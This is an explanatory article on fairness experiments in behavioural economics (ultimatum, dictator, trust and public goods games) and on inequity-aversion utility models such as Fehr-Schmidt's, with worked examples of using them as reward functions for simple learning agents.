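# Fairness in behavioural economics experiments and its use as a reward signal for artificial agents

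## The experiments and what a reward signal is

Behavioural economics is the study of how people make economic decisions in practice, and much of its evidence on fairness comes from short laboratory games played for real money. An experimenter gives two or more strangers a sum of money, sets the rules for dividing it, and pays them according to the result. Across these games, many participants have given up money to avoid, correct or punish a division they considered unfair. Economists model this behaviour with utility functions, formulas that give higher numbers to the outcomes a person would choose over others. In the simplest version, the number is the person's material payoff, meaning the money, points or task reward they receive. The versions that fit the experiments better add a fairness term to this payoff.

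Artificial agents that learn by trial and error use a number attached to each outcome, called the reward signal, and a programmer can use an economist's fairness function to calculate it. The agent's behaviour then depends on that function, which economists developed from games with particular rules, so this section describes the games first.

### Four games

In the ultimatum game, two players divide a sum of money, say ten dollars. The proposer offers the responder a share, which the responder accepts or rejects. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder accepts any offer above zero because rejecting it would leave them with nothing. A selfish proposer who foresees this offers zero or the smallest coin and keeps the rest.

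*A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) pooled 875 offers from experiments in several countries. Of these, 71 percent were between 0.4 and 0.5 of the sum being divided, and only 3.8 percent were below 0.2. More than half of the offers, 490, came from one Slovak experiment by Slonim and Roth, which contributed all ten rounds of play and counted offers as low if they were under 0.25 rather than 0.2. But the separate experiments agree well enough, with between 57 and 83 percent of the offers in each falling between 0.4 and 0.5.

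Responders frequently give up money to reject low offers, but they do so less often as the offered share or the stakes rise. Cooper and Kagel (2013) report in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, a survey of the experimental literature, that the Slovak responders rejected 26 percent of offers below half at the smallest stake and 14 percent at the largest, while the average offer fell only from 45 to 43 percent of the sum. Andersen and colleagues used top stakes a thousand times the lowest and instructions that encouraged proposers to offer little. At the highest stake, responders rejected one offer in 24.

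The dictator game removes the responder's veto. One player, the dictator, divides the ten dollars, and the other receives whatever the dictator gives. A selfish dictator keeps all ten. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments), found that 64 percent of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3 percent of the sum. The average depends on the rules of the game. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and found that dictators give less in versions that also let them take money from the other player.

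Comparing these two games is useful because they differ only in the veto. A proposer who offers five dollars out of ten in the ultimatum game could care about the responder, or could care only about money and fear a refusal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that responders accept an offer of two dollars half the time, four dollars nine times in ten, and five dollars always. The proposer then earns an average of $4 by offering two, $5.40 by offering four, and $5 by offering five, so one who cares only about money would offer four. Real data are similar. According to Cooper and Kagel, the most profitable offer in a typical ultimatum experiment is about 40 to 45 percent of the total, which makes it very hard to tell a generous proposer from a merely prudent one.

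A dictator has no refusal to fear, so whatever the dictator gives must have some other motive. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran the ultimatum and dictator games for real pay. The results differed significantly, and they concluded that fairness alone could not explain the offers. The most common offer fell from half the money in the ultimatum game to nothing in the dictator game, though a cluster of dictators still split the money equally. Fear of rejection therefore explains much of what proposers give, but some concern for the other player also plays a part. Responders' refusals are clearer evidence of a motive other than money, because responders move last and, in a single game with a stranger, have nothing to gain by refusing.

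In the trust game, both players start with ten dollars. The first mover sends any part of this to the second, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second mover returns any amount she chooses. If the first mover sends everything, the second holds 40 dollars and could return 20, leaving each with twice the starting amount. A selfish second mover returns nothing, so a selfish first mover who expects this sends nothing, and both end with ten dollars.

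Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe ran this experiment in 1995 with 32 pairs. According to *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a page in EconPort's online handbook of experimental economics, 30 of the 32 first movers sent money, 5.16 dollars on average, and they got back an average of about half a dollar less than they had sent. But of the 28 second movers whose partners had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and twelve returned more than the partner had sent. The game has since become a standard experiment. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount people send depends on whether they face a simulated counterpart.

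The returned money is not reliable evidence of reciprocity, which means returning kindness for kindness and harm for harm, even at a cost. *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary second movers with people who had received the money without any decision by the sender. The second group did not return significantly less, perhaps because many of them thought that the other player should have some.

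In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pool. Suppose there are four players with ten dollars each, and the experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. A player gets back only 40 cents of each dollar they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Yet each player ends with 16 dollars if all four contribute everything, and with only ten if nobody contributes anything. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three end with 12 dollars each and the fourth with 22. A situation like this, in which each individual gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does, is called a social dilemma.

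Costly punishment adds a second stage, in which players see what the others contributed and each may spend a dollar to destroy, say, three dollars of somebody else's money. A selfish player never does this, since it costs money and brings none in. Selfish players would know this about one another, so the threat of punishment would not deter them and contributions would stay at zero. The experiments refute both predictions. In Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, contributions sank to very low levels when players could not punish and ran at 50 to 95 percent of the endowment when they could. Players punished free riders heavily without any material benefit to themselves. Fehr and Gächter add in the 1999 working paper of the same study that players punished more the further someone fell short of the group's standard.

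### A learning agent as the responder

A small computer program, called the agent, can play the responder in the ultimatum game. In each round it observes an offer, a whole number from 0 to 10, and either accepts or rejects it. The programmer's code then sends the agent a number called the reward, and training pushes the agent to accumulate as much reward as possible. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Here the policy can be a table that lists the probability of accepting each of the eleven possible offers.

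Suppose the agent's only reward is the money it receives. At the start it accepts and rejects at random. For each offer size, it keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action. At an offer of 2, the average settles at 2 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, so the learning rule raises the probability of accepting. The same happens at every offer from 1 upwards. At an offer of 0, the two averages are equal, so the learning rule favours neither action. The trained agent behaves like the selfish responder in the theory, although the programmer never wrote a rule about selfishness.

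The agent may be slow to learn to accept low offers. Rejecting an offer of 1 costs it only one dollar, so the training signal is weak, and a half-trained agent could keep refusing small sums for a while as if it minded the unfairness. Some economists have proposed a similar explanation for human players. Fehr and Schmidt contrast their own theory with learning models, such as one by Roth and Erev, in which players care only about their own money but are not fully rational. A refusal alone does not show whether a player dislikes unfairness or is still learning.

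Over several rounds the agent's target is the return, the sum of its rewards over an episode (one complete run of play), usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward in the first round, $r_2$ the reward in the second, and so on, while $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces later rewards more than earlier ones. If the agent accepts an offer of 2 in each of ten rounds, its return is 20 without discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and about 13 with $\gamma = 0.9$.

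An agent that maximises return can behave differently from one that maximises immediate reward. If a proposer offers 2 until the first refusal and 4 after that, an agent that always accepts collects 20 over ten rounds, without discounting. An agent that refuses the first offer and accepts the rest collects 36. The claim that an agent rewarded only with money has reason to accept any positive offer therefore holds for a single round, or for a series of rounds in which refusals do not affect later offers. Experimenters guard against the same problem by changing partners. Cooper and Kagel note that in the typical ultimatum design each person plays about ten times, with a different partner each time.

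The programmer then changes one line of the code so that the reward is the agent's money minus half a point for every point by which the proposer comes out ahead, a simple relative of the function that Fehr and Schmidt proposed. An offer of 2 leaves the proposer with 8, a gap of 6, so accepting gives the agent a reward of 2 − 3 = −1. Rejecting gives a reward of 0, because both players get nothing and there is no gap. With the same learning rule as before, the agent learns to reject offers of 0, 1 and 2 and to accept anything from 3 upwards, which on the surface looks rather like how a person plays.

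### Describing choices and prescribing an objective

The formula in that last example can describe people's choices or set an agent's goal, and using fairness as a reward signal means moving from the first use to the second. An economist fits a utility function to choices that people have already made. Cooper and Kagel stress that the fairness models arose in this way, to organise results that experimenters already had. Such a function is good if it matches what people do. When a programmer uses the same function as a reward, it determines what the agent pursues, whether or not it accurately described the people in the experiment.

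Simplifications that are harmless in a description can matter a great deal in an objective. Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being better off than others, but leave them out of the model because such people have virtually no influence on the equilibrium in the games studied. That is a sensible reason for an economist. But a programmer has to decide whether an agent should enjoy being ahead, and the effect on the equilibrium of a laboratory game is hardly enough to decide that.

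Averages raise a similar difficulty. The average dictator gives away $2.83 of $10, but a large group give nothing and a smaller cluster give half, so the average is a fair summary of the population that doesn't describe most of its members. An agent needs one reward function, and somebody has to decide whether it should resemble the people who give nothing, the people who split equally, or a blend that few people resemble.

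The most serious problem is that several formulas can fit the same choice. A responder who refuses an offer of 2 out of 10 may dislike the gap, want to punish the proposer for being greedy, or be following a rule about how to divide money with strangers. An economist who only wants to predict refusals in this game can often leave the question open, but the three motives lead to different agents when used as rewards. If the other player receives a windfall by luck, an agent with a strong enough dislike of gaps will pay to destroy part of it, while an agent rewarded only for punishing greed will leave it alone because nobody has been greedy.

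Three questions are worth asking of any formula that someone proposes as a fairness reward:

- What must the agent observe in order to compute it?
- What behaviour maximises it?
- Is that behaviour what people mean by fair?

In the laboratory, players can easily observe each other's payoffs. The responder knows that there is $10 to split, so an offer of $2 means that the proposer keeps $8. Fehr and Schmidt point out that players do not even need to learn the final payoffs if everyone knows how the moves produce them. An agent working outside a game may know neither the payoffs nor how actions produce them. It also needs a reference group, the set of people or agents whose payoffs it compares with its own. Fehr and Schmidt take this to be everyone in the game, since the participants arrive as equals and get their roles at random. For other settings, they treat the choice of reference group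 as an empirical question.

The behaviour that maximises a reward formula depends on the game as well as on the formula. When Roth and colleagues had nine proposers bid for the agreement of one responder, the responder ended up with almost the whole sum within about six rounds in all four countries tested. Fehr and Schmidt prove that proposers who dislike inequality would bid this way, because no single bidder can prevent the unequal outcome and each would rather win than lose. A programmer who watched an inequality-averse agent only in that market could easily conclude that its reward contained no fairness term.

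The programmer cannot calculate whether the behaviour is fair. An agent that rejects an offer of 2 removes the gap between the players by destroying ten dollars. Many human responders do the same and would defend it. Some of them would probably reconsider if the offer had come from a random number generator instead of a greedy proposer, but the formula with the half-point penalty would give the agent the same reward either way.

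## Inequity aversion as a penalty on payoff gaps

The agent that lost half a point for every point by which the proposer came out ahead was maximising a cut-down version of the best-known fairness function in economics. Fehr and Schmidt published the full version in 1999. It subtracts one penalty when a player has less than the other player, and a separate, usually smaller penalty when the player has more. With two players, i and j, the utility of player i is

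$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max\{x_j - x_i,\,0\} - \beta_i \max\{x_i - x_j,\,0\}$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the material payoffs. The expression $\max\{x_j - x_i, 0\}$ equals the gap when the other player is ahead and zero otherwise, so at most one of the penalties applies at any time. The weight $\alpha$ is the envy parameter and $\beta$ is the guilt parameter, though nothing in the formula depends on the player feeling either emotion.

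Suppose a player has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. If this player has 4 and the other has 10, the player's utility is 4 − 6 = −2. If the player has 10 and the other has 4, it is 10 − 3 = 7. If both have 4, it is 4. The player therefore prefers both having 4 to having 4 while the other has 10, even though the other's extra money costs the player nothing.

The formula treats equal payoffs as the fair outcome. Fehr and Schmidt define inequity more broadly, as a departure from some reference outcome, and chose equality as the reference for laboratory experiments. When one person has done most of the work, equal payoffs may be the wrong reference, and a programmer would have to measure the gaps from a different one.

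### The limits on the two weights

Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta$ is no larger than $\alpha$, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead by the same amount. Their main evidence is a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, who asked people to rank outcomes that differed in how much they and another person received. People strongly disliked being behind, and many also disliked being ahead, though less strongly.

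They also assume that $\beta$ is at least 0, which leaves out people who enjoy being ahead, and below 1. If a player who is ahead burns a dollar, the gap closes by one dollar and guilt falls by $\beta$, so the player would burn it only if $\beta$ were above 1. Fehr and Schmidt consider such behaviour very implausible. Giving the dollar to the other player closes the gap by two dollars, since one payoff falls and the other rises. This reduces guilt by $2\beta$, so a player with $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1 will give a dollar away to reduce a lead but won't burn it.

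There is no such limit on $\alpha$. Suppose a player who is behind can pay one dollar to reduce the other's payoff by $k$ dollars. This shrinks the gap by $k - 1$ dollars, so paying is worthwhile if $\alpha(k-1) > 1$, or equivalently if $k > (1+\alpha)/\alpha$. The player must therefore be able to remove more than 2 dollars of the other's money per dollar paid if $\alpha = 1$, and more than 1.25 dollars if $\alpha = 4$. Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people are as envious as $\alpha = 4$ implies, because some responders refuse offers quite close to half. A later section covers how economists estimate these weights and how far the estimates are in dispute.

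### More than two players

In a group of n players, each player compares their own payoff with everyone else's, one person at a time:

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max\{x_j - x_i,\,0\} - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max\{x_i - x_j,\,0\}$$

Dividing by $n - 1$ turns each sum into an average over the other players. Without this division, the fairness terms would outweigh material payoff in any large group. A player with 4 points and an envy parameter of 1 loses 6 points of utility when the only other player has 10. If there were ten other players with 10 points each, the loss would still be 6, whereas adding up the gaps without dividing would make it 60.

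Because the penalty is divided by $n - 1$, adding agents can make an agent less willing to share. Suppose one player holds all the money in a group of $n$ and considers giving a dollar to one of the others. The giver's lead over all $n - 1$ players falls by a dollar, and the lead over the recipient falls by one more, so the gaps shrink by $n$ dollars in total, or $n/(n-1)$ after the division. Giving is therefore worthwhile only if $\beta$ is above $(n-1)/n$, which is 0.5 in a pair and 0.9 in a group of ten. An agent with $\beta = 0.6$ would share equally with one partner but keep everything in a group of ten.

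Fehr and Schmidt call the function self-centred because it contains no term for gaps between other people. A player with nothing therefore loses $5\alpha$ whether the two others have 5 each or one has 9 and the other has 1. Güth and van Damme ran a three-player version of the ultimatum game in 1998, in which a proposer divided money between herself, a responder who could refuse, and a receiver who could only take what came. Proposers gave the receiver little or nothing, and the experimenters found no refusal that they could clearly attribute to the receiver's low share. In a 2006 handbook chapter on theories of this kind, Fehr and Schmidt show that their function also implies that responders won't refuse for this reason. If the proposal is 5 for the proposer, 5 for the responder and 0 for the receiver, a responder with $\beta = 0.6$ gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 by accepting and 0 by refusing. No permitted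 value of $\beta$ would make the responder refuse on the receiver's behalf.

To compute this reward, an agent must observe its own payoff and that of every other member of its reference group, all in the same unit. It does not need to know who caused the outcome or what else they could have done.

### The ultimatum game

Let the sum of money be 1 and the offer be a share $s$ of it. If the responder accepts an offer below half, the responder has $s$, the proposer has $1 - s$, and the gap is $1 - 2s$. The responder's utility is then

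$$s - \alpha(1 - 2s)$$

Refusing leaves both players with nothing, so there is no gap and the utility is 0. Accepting is at least as good as refusing when $s - \alpha(1-2s) \geq 0$. Collecting the terms in $s$ gives $s(1 + 2\alpha) \geq \alpha$, and so the lowest acceptable offer is

$$s' = \frac{\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}$$

| Envy parameter of the responder | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
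| 1/3 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.44 |

As $\alpha$ grows, the threshold rises quickly at first and then flattens out, never reaching a half. This is because each dollar added to the offer closes the gap by two dollars, so it raises the responder's utility by $1 + 2\alpha$ rather than by 1. Even a mildly envious responder will refuse a fifth of the money. *Distribution*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics, works out the case of ten dollars and $\alpha = 0.5$, where the responder refuses anything under $2.50. The learning agent with the half-point penalty has the same threshold, so it refused 2 and accepted 3.

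Offers above half put the responder ahead, so the penalty comes from guilt rather than envy, and the utility of accepting becomes $s - \beta(2s - 1)$. This is positive for any $\beta$ below 1. Refusing would make the payoffs equal, but only by destroying the whole sum, most of which would have gone to the responder.

The threshold is a fraction of the sum, so the function predicts the same refusals for ten dollars as for ten thousand. The Slovak responders refused less often at higher stakes, which a fixed set of envy parameters cannot reproduce.

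The proposer's problem uses the guilt term. If the responder accepts an offer of up to half, the proposer's utility is

$$(1 - s) - \beta(1 - 2s) = (1 - \beta) + (2\beta - 1)s$$

This is a straight line in $s$, and whether it slopes up or down depends on whether $\beta$ is above or below 0.5. If $\beta$ is above 0.5, utility rises with the offer up to an equal split, so the proposer offers half. Offering more than half would cost the proposer money and leave them with less than the responder. If $\beta$ is below 0.5, the proposer wants to give as little as possible, and one who knows the responder's envy parameter offers exactly the threshold $s'$. At $\beta = 0.5$, every offer between the threshold and half gives the proposer the same utility.

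A proposer with $\beta = 0.4$ therefore offers 30 percent to a responder with $\alpha = 0.75$ and nothing to a responder with $\alpha = 0$. The guilt parameter $\beta$ has no effect on either offer, since a proposer with $\beta = 0$ would make the same two.

Real proposers don't know the responder's envy parameter, $\alpha$. A responder accepts an offer $s$ below half if their $\alpha$ is no more than $s/(1-2s)$, so the chance of acceptance is the proportion of responders with $\alpha$ at or below that value. This chance rises with the offer, as in the experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the responders have $\alpha = 1/3$ and half have $\alpha = 1$. An offer of 0.2 is accepted half the time and earns the proposer 0.4 on average. An offer of one third is always accepted and earns 0.67, so a completely selfish proposer would offer a third.

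### The dictator game and curved penalties

A dictator has the same utility as the proposer, $(1-\beta) + (2\beta-1)s$, but faces no threshold. The best gift is therefore half if $\beta$ is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. A dictator might choose an amount in between only if $\beta$ is exactly 0.5, when every gift from nothing to half gives the same utility.

People don't behave as the formula predicts. By Fehr and Schmidt's count, about 20 percent of dictators in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues gave nothing, 20 percent gave half, and 60 percent gave something in between. The results of an experiment by Andreoni and Miller fit better, with about 40 percent giving nothing, 40 percent giving half, and 20 percent giving something in between, but the formula nearly rules out those intermediate amounts. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the data clearly refute this prediction.

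A linear penalty is also awkward as a reward for a learning agent. Moving $\beta$ from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the dictator's best choice from keeping everything to giving away half. Near that point, the reward also varies little between splits, so it gives the agent almost no guidance. At $\beta = 0.51$, keeping everything is worth 0.49 and an equal split is worth 0.50, a difference that noise in training could easily hide.

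The repair that Fehr and Schmidt suggest is to make the penalty for being ahead curve upwards, so that each extra dollar of advantage hurts more than the one before. A squared gap is a simple example. Suppose a dictator with ten dollars gives away $g$ and has the utility

$$(10 - g) - b(10 - 2g)^2$$

where $b$ sets the strength of the penalty. Giving one more dollar costs a dollar and reduces the penalty at a rate of $4b(10 - 2g)$. The dictator stops giving when the two are equal, which happens when the remaining gap is $1/(4b)$. With $b = 0.05$ the gap is 5, so the dictator gives $2.50 and keeps $7.50. That is worth 6.25, against 5 for keeping everything and 5 for an equal split. Different values of $b$ produce different gifts, so a population of such dictators can fill in the middle of the range.

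But the squared penalty has its own defects. It is almost flat close to equality, so the dictator always keeps slightly more than half, whereas many real dictators give exactly half. Adding a straight-line penalty to the squared one restores the equal split for anyone whose $\beta$ is above 0.5. The squared penalty also depends on the unit of payoff. With the same $b$ and a hundred dollars to divide, the dictator still stops at a gap of five dollars and gives away $47.50. A programmer who rescales the task reward by a factor of ten would therefore unintentionally change how equally the agent shares. The straight-line function doesn't have this problem, because multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies every penalty by ten.

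Fehr and Schmidt used a linear penalty on payoff gaps because it made the model easy to solve, and they argue that a nonlinear penalty would not change their main results for markets or public goods. That seems right for the market with competing proposers, where the shape of the penalty doesn't affect the result.

### Nine proposers and one responder

In the market experiment by Roth and colleagues, nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept or refuse only the highest. A random draw broke ties, and the eight losing proposers got nothing. Fehr and Schmidt prove that, for any permitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the responder gets the whole sum in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome that no player could improve on by changing only their own behaviour.

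The argument starts with a losing proposer. There are ten players, so each one makes nine comparisons. The loser has nothing, the responder has $s$, the winner has $1 - s$ and the other losers have nothing. The loser's utility is

$$-\frac{\alpha}{9}s - \frac{\alpha}{9}(1-s) = -\frac{\alpha}{9}$$

The size of the winning offer does not affect a loser's utility. Whether the winner and the responder split the money evenly or one of them takes it all, the gaps between their payoffs and the loser's add up to the same total.

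A proposer who wins with an offer $s$ of at least half has

$$(1 - s) - \frac{\alpha}{9}(2s - 1) - \frac{8\beta}{9}(1 - s)$$

The winner's utility consists of the money the winner keeps, minus envy towards the responder and guilt towards the eight losers. Since $\beta$ is below 1, the guilt is always smaller than the money. As long as $s$ is below 1, the winner's envy is also smaller than a loser's envy of $\alpha/9$. Winning is therefore better than losing at every offer below the whole sum.

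If $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and all nine proposers offer 0.8, the winner's utility is about 0.04 and each loser's is about −0.11, so a proposer with one chance in nine of winning expects about −0.09. Raising the offer to 0.81 makes winning certain and gives a utility of about 0.04. Each proposer has the same reason to go slightly higher, and the bidding stops only when at least two offer the whole sum. All the proposers then get nothing, and none can change the result because another is still offering the whole sum. The responder accepts because taking it all is worth $1 - \beta$, which is more than the 0 from refusing.

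A proposer who wants an even split and offers half loses to someone who offers more. Two proposers would be enough to give the responder everything. Fehr and Schmidt suggest a demanding test of this, in which both proposers are people who have proved very averse to inequality in other games.

Competition among responders also produces unequal outcomes, but in the proposer's favour. Güth, Marchand and Rulliere had one proposer make an offer to several responders, any of whom could accept it. By the fifth round, 71 percent of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15 percent of the money. This was one study with few independent observations, and Fehr and Schmidt doubt that play had settled. A responder who would refuse 15 percent in a two-player game cannot prevent the inequality here if another responder is going to accept. If the proposer's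 guilt is below the limit for groups, a single responder with $\alpha = 0$ is enough to make zero the only equilibrium offer.

Changing one rule can reverse the result. Fehr and Schmidt describe a variant of the nine-proposer game in which the responder may choose any offer, not only the highest, and the chosen proposer may then withdraw it, leaving everyone with nothing. If the players are selfish, the option to withdraw doesn't change the outcome. But an envious proposer who has promised the responder nearly everything would rather withdraw, so the responder has a reason to choose a more equal offer that the proposer will honour. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that competition makes fairness irrelevant only where none of the competitors can punish the player on the other side by destroying some of the money.

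Public goods games depend on the rules in the same way, with envy making cooperation harder unless players can punish each other, when it can make cooperation easier. In the four-player game described earlier, a contributor loses 60 cents of each dollar and avoids at most $\beta$ in guilt, so anyone with $\beta$ below 0.6 contributes nothing. If even one player is like this, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, because the others would suffer too much from falling behind the free rider. If players can punish, and destroying a dollar of someone else's money costs 20 cents, a single player with $\alpha$ above 1.5 and $\beta$ of at least 0.6 can sustain full contributions from all four, even if the other three are selfish. The threat of punishment works because this player dislikes being behind a free rider enough to pay for it.

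The experimental data broadly fit the model's predictions. Fehr and Schmidt found that 73 percent of the 1,042 participants across a dozen sets of experiments without punishment contributed nothing in the final round. In the experiment with punishment, about 80 percent contributed everything. However, full contribution is not the only equilibrium, so they have to argue that players would settle on it because it is efficient and treats everyone alike.

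Choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a reward therefore does not determine how equal the outcomes will be. An agent with the same weights can split the money equally in one game and help to give all of it to one player in another. The result depends on whether the rules of the environment let a single agent's action change the gaps.

### Comparing one's share with the average

At about the same time, Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC*, developed a model in which people care about their own payoff and about their share of the total, but make no comparisons with particular individuals. (The letters stand for equity, reciprocity and competition.) Player i's share is

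$$\sigma_i = \frac{x_i}{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}$$

or $1/n$ if the total is zero. Utility is some function of $x_i$ and $\sigma_i$. For a given share, more money is never worse. For a given amount of money, utility is highest when the share is exactly $1/n$, and falls away on both sides at an increasing rate. Bolton and Ockenfels do not commit themselves to one formula, but an example that meets the conditions is $x_i - b(\sigma_i - 1/n)^2$.

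An agent can compute this reward from its own payoff, the group total and the number of players, whereas the Fehr-Schmidt function requires every individual payoff. The two models often make similar predictions in two-player games, where the total reveals the other player's payoff, but their predictions diverge with three or more players.

Consider a player who gets 4 while the other two also get 4 each, written (4, 4, 4), and then the same player with 4 while the others get 7 and 1, written (4, 7, 1). In both cases the player has 4 out of 12, which is exactly one third, so the share model assigns both outcomes the same utility. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the equal outcome is worth 4 and the unequal one is worth

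$$4 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1)(3) - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)(3) = 1.75$$

The player is 3 behind one person and 3 ahead of the other. Both gaps count against the outcome, but they cancel out in the player's share of the total payoff.

Charness and Rabin gave people nearly this choice in 2002. One participant chose between payoffs of (575, 575, 575) and (900, 300, 600), where the last number in each was their own. Their share is a third either way, so the share model predicts that they will take the extra 25. As Fehr and Schmidt report in the handbook chapter, 54 percent chose the equal payoffs. The Fehr-Schmidt function predicts that choice for anyone whose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to more than one sixth. The choices of the other 46 percent are not evidence for the share model, since a selfish person would also take the extra 25. The result also doesn't show that the 54 percent were comparing the others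 with themselves, because someone who only wanted to help the player left with 300 would have made the same choice.

In an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, an observer with, say, 50 units watched a divider decide how much of 100 units to give to a third person who had nothing. The observer could then reduce the divider's payoff by three units for each unit spent. Because the observer begins with a third of the total, the share model implies that they should never punish, but about 60 percent did. Fehr and Schmidt take this as a sign that many people care about inequality between others. That may be so, but their own function can also produce the punishment, even though it only compares the observer's payoff with each of the other two. If the divider keeps everything, each unit spent narrows the observer's gap to the divider by two and to the third person by one. This is worth $\alpha +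 \beta/2$ to the observer, who gives up 1 unit of payoff. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain is 1.25, so the observer punishes.

The share model also implies that a player with a below-average payoff doesn't care which other player loses money. Suppose the payoffs are 4 for the agent, 1 for a second player and 10 for a third. The agent has 4 out of 15, which is less than a third, and would like a larger share. Destroying one unit raises the agent's share to 4 out of 14, whether the unit comes from the player with 10 or the player with 1. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function with the same weights as before, the agent's utility rises from 0.25 to 0.75 if the richest player loses the unit and falls to 0 if the poorest does. Fehr and Schmidt made this objection about public goods games, where the share model predicts that contributors with below-average payoffs would be as willing to punish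 each other as the free rider.

In the dictator game, the share model allows intermediate gifts because its penalty curves. It rules out exactly equal splits because the penalty is negligible close to equality, so the dictator still gains by keeping another cent. The straight-line penalty allows equal splits but not intermediate gifts.

The model's dependence on the total payoff also causes problems when payoffs can be negative. Suppose two players start with nothing and one may take up to five dollars from the other. The payoffs add up to zero whatever the taker does, so the model sets the taker's share to a half and predicts that everyone takes the full five dollars. Fehr and Schmidt point out that their own function avoids this because it uses the gaps between payoffs, which stay the same when everyone's payoff changes by the same amount. The problem matters more for artificial agents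 than for laboratory participants, who seldom end up with a negative payoff. An agent's task reward can easily be negative, and with payoffs of 3 and −2 the first agent's share of the total is 300 percent.

Colin Camerer noticed a related case, an ultimatum game in which a refusal leaves each player with a tenth of what the proposal would have given them. If the offer is 1 out of 10, the responder and proposer get 1 and 9 if the responder accepts, and 0.1 and 0.9 if not. Refusing doesn't change the responder's share, so the share model predicts that responders will accept any offer, however small. A Fehr-Schmidt responder with $\alpha = 1$ gets a utility of −7 from accepting and −0.7 from refusing, and so refuses.

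## Weighting other people's payoffs, the total and the worst-off

A Fehr-Schmidt player who is behind gains utility whenever the other player loses money, even if nobody else receives it. Other economists doubted that many people are like this, and wrote utility functions in which a gain to anybody makes an outcome better, though a gain to a poor person may count for more. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, call a person altruistic if their utility always rises with the material payoffs of others. Refusing an ultimatum offer destroys money that the players could have had, so an agent with this kind of reward would never refuse one and could not deter low offers.

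### Different weights when ahead and when behind

In 2002 Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, wrote a player's utility as a weighted average of the two payoffs, with a weight that depends on who has more. Leaving aside a term for how the other player has behaved, it is

$$U_i = \begin{cases} (1-\rho)\,x_i + \rho\,x_j & \text{if } x_i \geq x_j \\ (1-\sigma)\,x_i + \sigma\,x_j & \text{if } x_i < x_j \end{cases}$$

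Here $\rho$ is the weight on the other player's payoff when player i is ahead, and $\sigma$ is the weight when player i is behind. As *Distribution* points out, this is the Fehr-Schmidt function in another notation, with $\beta = \rho$ and $\alpha = -\sigma$, so an agent needs the same observations to compute it. The new part is the range of values that Charness and Rabin allow.

| Weights | What the player wants |
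|---|---|
| $\sigma < 0 < \rho < 1$ | Smaller gaps |
| $\sigma \leq \rho < 0$ | To be further ahead |
| $0 < \sigma \leq \rho < 1$ | More for both players, especially the poorer one |
| $\rho = \sigma = 1/2$ | A larger total |
| $\rho = 1$, $\sigma = 0$ | A larger minimum |

Charness and Rabin tested these possibilities in 29 short games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In the payoff pairs below, the chooser's own payoff comes last.

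Some participants chose between (400, 400) and (750, 375), where the second number is the chooser's own payoff. About half chose (750, 375), giving up 25 so that the other player would get 350 more, even though this left them far behind. No permitted values of the envy and guilt parameters can produce that choice, but in the new notation it only requires $\sigma$ to be above 1/15.

Others chose between (800, 200) and (0, 0), which is a low ultimatum offer without a proposer. Anyone with an envy parameter above 1/3 should prefer (0, 0), but none of the 36 choosers did. Charness and Rabin acknowledge that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because refusals were rare in their games even when the other player had brought about the unequal split (6 of 58).

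Gap aversion had the most support when choosing equality cost the chooser nothing. Given a choice between (400, 400) and (750, 400), 31 percent chose equality, reducing the other player's payoff by 350 without raising their own.

People were much more willing to give up 100 to raise another player's payoff by 400 if that player would not overtake them. With the other player's payoff listed first, 73 percent made the sacrifice when it changed (200, 700) to (600, 600), but only 33 percent did when it changed (300, 600) to (700, 500).

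Charness and Rabin fitted one pair of weights to all 903 choices by second movers and lone choosers. They found $\rho = 0.42$ and $\sigma = -0.01$, and could not distinguish the second from zero. On average, people gave substantial weight to a poorer person's payoff and ignored a richer person's. Like the average dictator's gift, these weights average over different types of people. When the chooser's own money was not at stake, Charness and Rabin attribute roughly 70 percent of decisions to concern for the total and the worst-off, 20 percent to gap aversion and 10 percent to competitiveness.

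For larger groups, they combine a player's own payoff with the smallest payoff and the total:

$$V_i = (1-\lambda)\,x_i + \lambda\left[\delta \min(x_1,\dots,x_n) + (1-\delta)(x_1 + \dots + x_n)\right]$$

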